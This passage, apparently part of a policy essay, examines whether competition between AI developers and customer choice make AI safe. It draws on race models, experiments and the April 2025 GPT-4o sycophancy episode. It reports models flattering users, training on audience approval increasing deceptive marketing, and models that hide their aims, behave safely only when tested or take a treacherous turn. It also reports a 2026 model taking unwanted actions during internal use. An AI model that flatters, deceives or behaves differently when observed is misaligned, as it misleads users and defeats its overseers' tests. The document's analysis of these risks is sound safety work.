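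Fear of disaster therefore does restrain firms, and free-market optimists are right to count it. But the firms in this model know how large the risk is and where the safety threshold lies, while real developers disagree about both. If one of two rivals thinks the risk is 12% a year and the other thinks it is 2%, the second will race whatever the first does. Safety research also advances in the model without either firm paying for it, so the model can't show whether competition reduces spending on that research.

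### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Each firm divides its scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. This differs from ordinary markets, where more competitors usually mean better products.

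They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for firms, but they race anyway. In UChicago Harris (2026), a university account of the paper, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

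A simple example shows how joining a dangerous race to build AGI can be rational. Suppose every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and a firm that builds AGI successfully gains 50. If AGI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the winner's expected payoff is −25, and everyone would do better if nobody built it. But a firm whose only rival is going to build it anyway expects −50 if it stays out. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −37.5. It will join unless doing so raises the chance of catastrophe above 60%.

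According to Bueno de Mesquita, this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. Andreessen's story about bootleggers could also be true, since a rule that slowed the race by limiting the number of firms would protect the firms already in it.

In the model, limiting computing power could make AI more dangerous when few firms compete. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also lowers the risk. UChicago Harris explains that firms with few rivals spend some of the extra money on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances.

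### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

A developer might hurry because it prefers money sooner, because it ignores part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan (2026) separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, three companies develop AI during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower company knows more about safety by the time its models become dangerous.

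Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of risk added up over the whole period. In Gan's calibration a racing company needs a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, made up of three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25 points.
- Shared hazard contributes 0.50 points. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the reduction in total danger has to be three times as large before delay seems worthwhile.
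- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points.

A common rule that set one pace for all three companies in their joint interest would accept an extra month for a reduction of just 0.25 points. That makes a large difference to the outcome:

| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
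| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |

Gan takes the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 7.5 points also depend on an assumption, that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan finds that discounting and shared hazard cannot explain so large a share, and attributes the rest to the contest. If real companies move fast because they think the danger is small, this method would wrongly count the effect of that belief as an effect of the contest.

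The share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which the contest and shared hazard are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after shared hazard closes only 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger reacts three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it.

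Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies in the model would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same increase and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

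That comparison probably makes audits look weaker than they would be. To race harder, the companies in the model put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because Gan leaves out the money they earn from customers along the way, but a real company could not stop serving its customers so easily. The common rule is also close to a complete halt, since it allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Under the more realistic limit of 12 extra months, the risk falls only to 47%, even with no additional spending on safety.

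### How people behave in an experimental race

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them. The two players in each pair acted as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, they simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

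The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

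These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. When the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and expects about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects only about 7.

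Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe, even where the maximum risk was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

Players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This suggests that one careless company could make others careless, but also that restraint can spread.

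The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

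Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been safer without one. A setback did not hurt the other player or anyone outside the game, so players had no shared disaster to fear. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge these limits and describe their findings about copying and falling behind as exploratory. The experiment is modest evidence that rivals respond to each other's risk-taking, but it offers little evidence of how managers with years to plan would behave.

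### What if the prize does not go to one winner?

A race is less intense if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the first company into a market often has no lasting advantage. Later entrants can benefit from its research, learn what customers want and wait until regulations are clearer. If AI works like this, they write, companies are less likely to sacrifice safety for speed. They say their own analysis considers more pessimistic scenarios.

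AI development may also be a race with no finish line, in which companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as computer chip makers do. Askell and colleagues think such a race still encourages companies to rush when they are close together. If one company gains a big lead, it has less reason to give up safety for speed, so a market with a clear leader might be safer than one with several equals. A bigger gap between the top two teams has a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*.

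Gan's contest doesn't require a single dominant winner either. A company that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive together. That moderate advantage is enough to produce the 18-month race. When Gan makes early arrival half as decisive, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The leader's advantage would have to be very small to remove most of the danger.

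Open-source development could in theory eliminate the advantage. Gan shows that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. They would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. This gives some support to Kurzweil and Andreessen, who both favour open source, though not as a way to slow development. But a market would be unlikely to produce such openness, because a company that kept its best findings private would regain its lead. Gan adds that real releases are delayed and that foreign rivals can read them too.

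### Could a careful company start a race to the top?

Some people hope that competition will instead push safety up, in a "race to the top" where a leading developer adopts higher safety standards and its rivals follow. The rivals might follow because customers, employees and governments come to expect those standards, or because a cautious leader puts less pressure on them to hurry.

The second of these reasons has some support in theory. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly causes its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This helps the case for markets, since a firm could make such a commitment for selfish reasons. But a promise that the firm could drop whenever it fell behind would not have the same effect, because rivals would not believe it.

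Gan is less hopeful. When one of three companies slows down slightly, the others may slow down or speed up, depending on how the prize compares with what each company would keep if it lost. With Gan's figures, the two tendencies cancel out, so the others don't change speed. But if one company nearly stops its capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

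In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one firm is ahead and the two manage to slow down, the leader holds back while the other keeps racing until it catches up. A developer who believes the most careful company needs to stay in front will find it hard to give up its lead this way, and may keep racing so that it can lead on safety later.

Standards spread more easily when they take little time to meet. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. A company can copy such a document without falling behind, but matching a delay of several months is much harder, and delay matters most in the race models.

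### Rivalry between states

A rule that binds every company in one country does not apply to foreign competitors. Kurzweil made this point in arguing against the proposed pause in 2023, and Thierer makes it against bans in general. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

States may be even less willing than companies to lose. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some people expressed that preference during the Cold War with the slogan "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The formula *s*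 = μ / (*ne*) still works when enmity is above 1. With μ = 1, two states with an enmity of 2 would choose a safety level of 0.25, only slightly higher than the 0.2 that five companies choose when *e* = 1.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and money for research on keeping AI aligned with human aims, and would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. The race would also encourage secrecy, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

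In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the governments of the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI although they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Under the usual theory of investment, an investor facing extreme uncertainty should wait, because waiting brings information and keeps the option to invest open. Tan explains the acceleration with a pre-emption game, in which each side hurries for fear that the other will move first.

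Foreign rivalry is a good reason to doubt that one country can make AI safe by slowing down on its own. But it is not a reason to leave AI to the market, because unregulated companies would face the same foreign competitors and would also race against one another. A domestic rule could at least end the race among the country's own companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, two governments that both feared disaster enough could restrain each other without a treaty, provided each could see what the other was building.

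## Do customers reward the qualities that make AI safe?

Developers in a race also compete for customers, so the race's effect on safety depends partly on what customers choose. In Kurzweil's view, market acceptance decides which technical steps survive. AI developers also use customers' choices to train the next version of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives a model a prompt, scores the responses with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before release, a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, and the company looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it.

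When a company lets users vote between versions of a model, even a slight preference can almost always decide the result. If each user has a 55% chance of preferring the more flattering version, and the company releases whichever version wins a vote of 1,000 users, the flattering one will win about 999 times in 1,000. This can happen even though nearly half the users prefer the other version and even if nobody at the company likes flattery.

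What matters, then, is which qualities these signals favour. Three kinds of safety fare quite differently:

- Reliability is safety that customers see and want. Fewer deleted files and fewer hallucinations both belong here.
- Restraint is safety that customers see and may not want. A model shows restraint when it refuses a dangerous request or tells a user that he is in the wrong, and a company shows it when it delays a release to run more tests.
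- Freedom from hidden misalignment is safety that customers cannot see. A model with aims it does not reveal looks the same to them as a model without any.

Customer choice should make AI more reliable, but restraint is harder to sell. Suppose one in 10,000 biology questions comes from someone planning harm, and a filter blocks that question along with 1% of the innocent ones. The filter then turns away about 100 innocent customers for every dangerous one. Those customers know they were refused an answer, but the people the filter protected never find out. New York's drivers were in a similar position when they favoured lenient garages.

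### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions.

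OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first post, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

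OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but none of the checks required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

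OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". By that description, the update was a mild case of misalignment that customer approval helped to produce.

But the market, or at least the public, also helped to correct it. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. No regulator had ordered this. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to expert testers. Few industries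 fix a faulty product that quickly, and an optimist can reasonably count the episode as a case of reputational pressure working.

This was an easy case, though, because the flattery was blatant, millions of people could compare the update with the previous week's version, and OpenAI could still restore that version. The users whose ratings had supported the release were also reacting to something different from what the critics complained about, since a person can enjoy a single flattering answer and still object to a model that flatters everybody. If the change had been half as large or spread over a year, it might have earned equally good ratings and no complaints.

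### Why flattery sells

Milder flattery was common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models from several developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers gave the models general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026).

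Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

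| After a sycophantic reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also had more trust in the flattering model's competence and integrity. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than another person, but the flattery was no less effective.

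Participants judged the flattering and the disapproving replies to be about equally neutral, according to Schneier on Security, though Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford News (2026) that users are aware that models flatter. Someone may know that chatbots flatter people in general and still think a particular answer about a quarrel is fair, so this knowledge does not help a customer much when choosing between products.

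These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply in between, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some participants may therefore have preferred the flattering model only because the other one scolded them. Participants were also asked what they would do after just one conversation, and they spent no money. Over a year, customers whose friendships were going badly might come to value a franker adviser, but only if they suspected that the chatbot was part of the problem.

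Part of the harm also falls on people other than the subscriber, such as the person who never gets an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, since the feature that causes the harm also keeps users coming back.

### What happens to models trained on people's choices

Cheng and colleagues showed that people like flattery, but they did not train a model on those preferences, as Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) did in *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues trained a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, on ratings of chatbot answers that participants in an earlier study had given two years before. When they invited the participants back, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models trained on the ratings to the original, and also to a model that had only been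 given a description of them. The trained models were more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in the short term and that the long-term effects may be harmful, but the experiment did not follow anyone for long enough to test this.

Honesty is a more serious matter than flattery. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked what happens to it when a model learns to win customers. They worked with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for a candidate and writing social media posts about the news. The training went as follows:

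1. A model wrote two messages about the same real product, candidate or news story.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, read both messages, commented on them and picked one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the messages that most of the audience had picked. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. GPT-4o checked messages about fresh products, candidates and stories for falsehoods and other faults.

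The models had instructions to stay truthful. After the second version of the training, GPT-4o flagged these shares of their messages:

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
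| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the faults became more common, but they began from low levels. El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing in their summary, which is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. That increase is also within the noise, because GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of the gradings the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much too large to dismiss as noise, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

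El and Zou repeated the work with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of a life story. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. The sales finding is therefore the most robust, and Llama's increase in sales misrepresentation, from 2.4% to 3.6%, appeared in all three gradings. The populism finding also held, but populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false, and it is debatable whether it counts as misalignment.

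Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56%. But they saw only the descriptions, not the products. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product listing never mentioned silicone. A buyer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users may punish such inventions, which their simulated audience had no way to detect. The danger is greater with news stories or claims about a politician's record, because no product arrives to contradict them.

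Later experiments are related to this one but do not repeat it, and their results are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among AI agents that bargained with each other, and warns of the same risk wherever developers train agents for financial gain. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents bid against each other, some models won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. They lied more often when allowed to, so heavy lying seems to have lost them bids, though moderate lying did not. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one training method produced no clear change in behaviour, and that training for honesty made a model lie less.

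That last result matters for the optimist's case. Training pushes models towards whatever earns the reward, not towards deceit as such, so a developer that rewarded honesty could get more of it. It is unclear whether customers would pay that developer for doing so.

### What people will pay for

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Jennifer Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Each made six choices between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how the provider handled conversations. They placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. People will evidently pay for a protection if they understand it and it protects them personally.

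In another experiment, reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who used personalised AI bid more than theory predicted. The paper adds that real labels may not do so well, since few can promise that nothing will go wrong. Price also matters. In an experiment with 1,989 Americans, Ash, Capozza and Galletta found that making a service free sharply raised interest in it (*Demand for Conversational AI*).

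None of these experiments measured what people would pay for a model that was less likely to deceive them or to help a stranger build a weapon. Privacy is the closest comparison, but it favors the free-market argument because a leak harms the customer who bought the plan. Customers would probably pay less to protect other people.

Jennifer Zou also measured trust. Among people who knew of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three platforms they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. She concludes that trust comes from use rather than reputation. Some of the gap may instead exist because people who trust a product are more likely to start using it. Trust that does come from use may also be partly a response to flattery, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a model more after it had flattered them.

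### Akerlof's used cars

Customers willing to pay for safety may still not get it if they cannot recognise it. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 article on used cars. He described *information asymmetry*, in which the seller knows more about the product than the buyer.

Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and half are lemons, which have hidden faults. A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell it for $8,000. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer, and its owner will sell it for $3,000. If buyers could tell them apart, every car would sell, and both buyers and sellers would gain.

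But only the owners know which cars are lemons. A buyer who picks at random gets a car worth $7,000 on average and will not pay more than that. Owners of sound cars want at least $8,000, so they keep them. Buyers realise that every car still for sale must be a lemon and offer at most $4,000. No sound cars are sold, although each sale would have left the buyer and seller a combined $2,000 better off.

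The collapse is not inevitable. If sound cars make up a share *q* of the total, buyers will offer up to $4,000 + $6,000*q*. Sound cars can still sell when *q* is above two-thirds, because the offer then exceeds $8,000. If the share is lower, honest sellers need a way to prove their cars' quality. A mechanic's inspection would work if it cost less than the $2,000 gained by trading a sound car. A warranty would also work, because owners know whether their cars are sound, and promising free repairs costs far less on a sound car.

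AI developers have private knowledge of this kind. A company knows how many of its planned tests it skipped and what its staff thought of the results, and customers usually do not. If two chatbots look equally good to customers, a careful developer has higher costs but cannot charge more. The privacy label in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* serves the same purpose as the mechanic, and people paid for it because it resolved their uncertainty about privacy.

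### A fault that the seller cannot see either

Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but AI developers often do not, which is a worse problem than asymmetry. Like Wood's kind robot, a model may fail in a situation that no tester thought of. It may also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Grey and Segerie call the extreme case a treacherous turn, in which a system seems aligned during training but reveals other priorities once it is in use and capable enough. OpenAI's own evaluations missed even GPT-4o's flattery, a far simpler failure that involved no concealment.

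Suppose 10 of every 100 models have hidden aims that would make them dangerous. A test catches half of these and passes all the harmless ones, so 95 models pass, of which 5 are dangerous. Buying a model that passed cuts a customer's risk of getting a dangerous one from 10% to 5.3%, a worthwhile reduction. But if the dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and behave safely during the test, all 100 pass and the risk stays at 10%. Repeating the test would not lower it. If developers retrain each failing model until it passes, some may lose their dangerous aims while others may only learn to hide them better.

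The usual remedies for a lemons market work poorly here because a developer that cannot tell whether its own model is sound has no private knowledge to reveal. It might offer a warranty in good faith and be wrong, and a careless rival that felt equally sure could offer the same one. Extra work on hidden misalignment therefore earns a developer little even if it succeeds, because the safer and riskier models pass the same tests, satisfy customers equally well and sell for the same price. An accident might eventually reveal the difference, but only after customers have bought both models.

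### Business buyers, reviewers and outside testers

Optimists reply that ordinary customers do not have to judge an AI's safety themselves. Most people cannot assess a car's brakes, but they buy cars with good brakes because experts test them and publish the results. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) argue that companies that show a stronger commitment to users' rights and welfare may win over safety-conscious consumers, businesses and regulators.

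Market pressure from business customers can make AI more reliable. A hospital that wants accurate summaries of patient records can compare several models on a thousand old cases and buy the best. If enough customers demand accuracy, developers will improve the underlying model for everybody. But the benefit takes a long time to reach services that businesses do not buy. In Jennifer Zou's survey, 79% of people with a paid ChatGPT plan paid for it themselves, compared with 28% of those with a paid plan for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A firm buying an office assistant also has no particular reason to check how the model advises lonely people.

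Outside testers can also expose hidden faults, as Cheng and colleagues did with flattery. Anyone can now measure how often a model sides with a user who is in the wrong, and a newspaper could publish a ranking of models. The ranking would help customers find a frank adviser if they want one, but it would do little about customers who like being flattered, and a company could even use it as a guide to what sells.

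Expert buyers do even less to encourage restraint that protects strangers. A bank that tests a chatbot to protect its customers has little commercial reason to care whether the same model would help someone design a virus, unless the bank could face legal or reputational consequences.

Reviewers also depend on what developers let them see. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes an information gap that separates companies from the public and independent researchers. It concludes that companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily, and recommends laws that require transparency. Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave companies in the summer of 2025 for their plans to control AGI. No company scored above a D, so a customer relying on the grades could have picked only the least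 bad one. The grades also assess a company's preparations, so a buyer cannot infer from them whether a particular model has hidden aims.

Outside experts have the same difficulty as the developer in detecting hidden misalignment. They can invent stranger tests, disguise them as ordinary work, or study what happens inside the model instead of relying on its answers. Any of these might catch a fault that the developer missed, which is reason enough to have a second team with different habits. But outside experts can report only what they find, so if nobody can yet tell a sound model from one that behaves well only when it is observed, their reports won't help customers tell the difference.

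## Can trial and error in the market work if a failure cannot be undone?

Developers do not have to foresee every fault if they can correct faults in the next version. Kurzweil's small steps rely on learning from mistakes in this way. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it, and have time to correct it before the next step. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes this process as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. The paper argues that the cycle is especially hard to sustain for AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and its use sometimes leads to harm indirectly.

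Trial and error depends most on surviving the error. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Nobody could have corrected anything in that time, but people could repair the damage afterwards and do better next time. Kurzweil's favourite example, the long contest with computer viruses, consists entirely of repairable failures like this.

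### An error that nobody can take back

Kurzweil himself repeats Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI. A manufacturer can recall a car because the car does not resist or copy itself. An AI that could rewrite its own design might do both, and its copies could end up on computers its developers did not control. Yudkowsky concludes that the first design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors".

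A model could invent citations or crash every day and still meet that standard, as long as people could switch it off and repair it. But developers get all their practice on models they can still correct. They then have to succeed with the first one they cannot correct, and they may not know in advance which one that is.

Even a small risk adds up over many releases. Suppose each new model brings a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can undo, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* releases is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 90% for 10 releases, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 99% chance of getting through 50, the risk per release would have to be about one in 5,000. The 1% is only an illustration, and the risk need not stay constant:

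| Risk of irrecoverable failure per release | Chance of getting through 50 releases |
|---|---|
| 1% every time | 61% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each release | 91% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a twentieth with each release | 12% |

Optimists expect the risk to fall because developers learn from each model, while critics expect it to rise because each model is more capable than the last. The formula does not show who is right.

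Customers who judge AI by its safety record learn very little about the risk of a failure that cannot be undone. If each release carried a 1% risk of disaster, developers would still have a 61% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. If the disaster is human extinction, anyone alive to check the record will find it clean, however high the risk was.

### How quickly would AI have to improve?

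Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish two ways AGI might become far more powerful than people. In a soft takeoff, this happens slowly enough for people to stay involved and adjust the systems. In a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, which leaves little time to correct errors. Any plan to integrate AGI into society, including Kurzweil's, depends on a soft takeoff, because in a hard takeoff a small group of AGIs could gain control before the integration had got very far.

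Gradual progress would also let developers improve an AI's ethics piece by piece, without first working out a complete theory of human values. Kurzweil wants something similar from his small steps. But the steps have to be slow compared with the time it takes to find a fault. If customers need nine months to discover a serious fault and the developer releases a new model every three months, the developer will have released three more models by then. Those models may have the same fault if the developer used the faulty one to help build them.

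AI progress that starts slowly can still become fast. If AI does its share of AI research almost instantly, only the human share takes time. Progress is then twice as fast when people do half the work they used to do, which society might manage, but 100 times as fast when they do 1% of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the early period could create a false sense of security. They also point out that a soft takeoff may produce many competing AGIs, and that those least burdened by goals such as respecting human values might win. Competition would then work against the values that Kurzweil expects it to favour.

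Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that one of its models had found a significantly better way to train a small language model, and that another model, Opus 4.7, had then built on the discovery. Here AI contributed to AI research, though on a small benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), published in April, finds that data on AI use can support either side. People took up ChatGPT at record speed, but the effect on the whole economy was not yet visible,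 which could mean that AI spreads slowly or that firms are still reorganising before the gains arrive.

### Harm before anyone buys

The market tests a model when customers decide whether to use it. By then the model may have been active for months. It attempts tasks during training, testers try to make it misbehave, and the developer's staff use it in their work.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. This was one of several incidents that year in which models misbehaved during training, testing or internal use. Customers could not have prevented this one by refusing to buy the model, because OpenAI had not yet offered it to them.

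Internal use would matter even more if AI began to accelerate its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI laboratories can adopt new models faster than almost anyone else because they have the expertise and face little regulation. The most capable model may therefore be one that no customer has tried. The calculation above would have to use the number of powerful models that developers build and run, including those they never sell.

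An optimist could reply that a company which hopes to sell a model will not tolerate one that causes trouble in its own offices. That is true of most faults, and the company sees them first. But the hope of sales prevents a disaster only if somebody at the company recognises the danger in time. Before the model goes on sale, the outsiders whom a disaster would hurt have no say, even as customers.

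### OpenAI's case for releasing models in stages

OpenAI releases its systems gradually, an approach it calls iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to think of AGI as arriving at a single moment, and it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

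The incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026 is good evidence for this approach. After pausing access, OpenAI took these steps:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop it.
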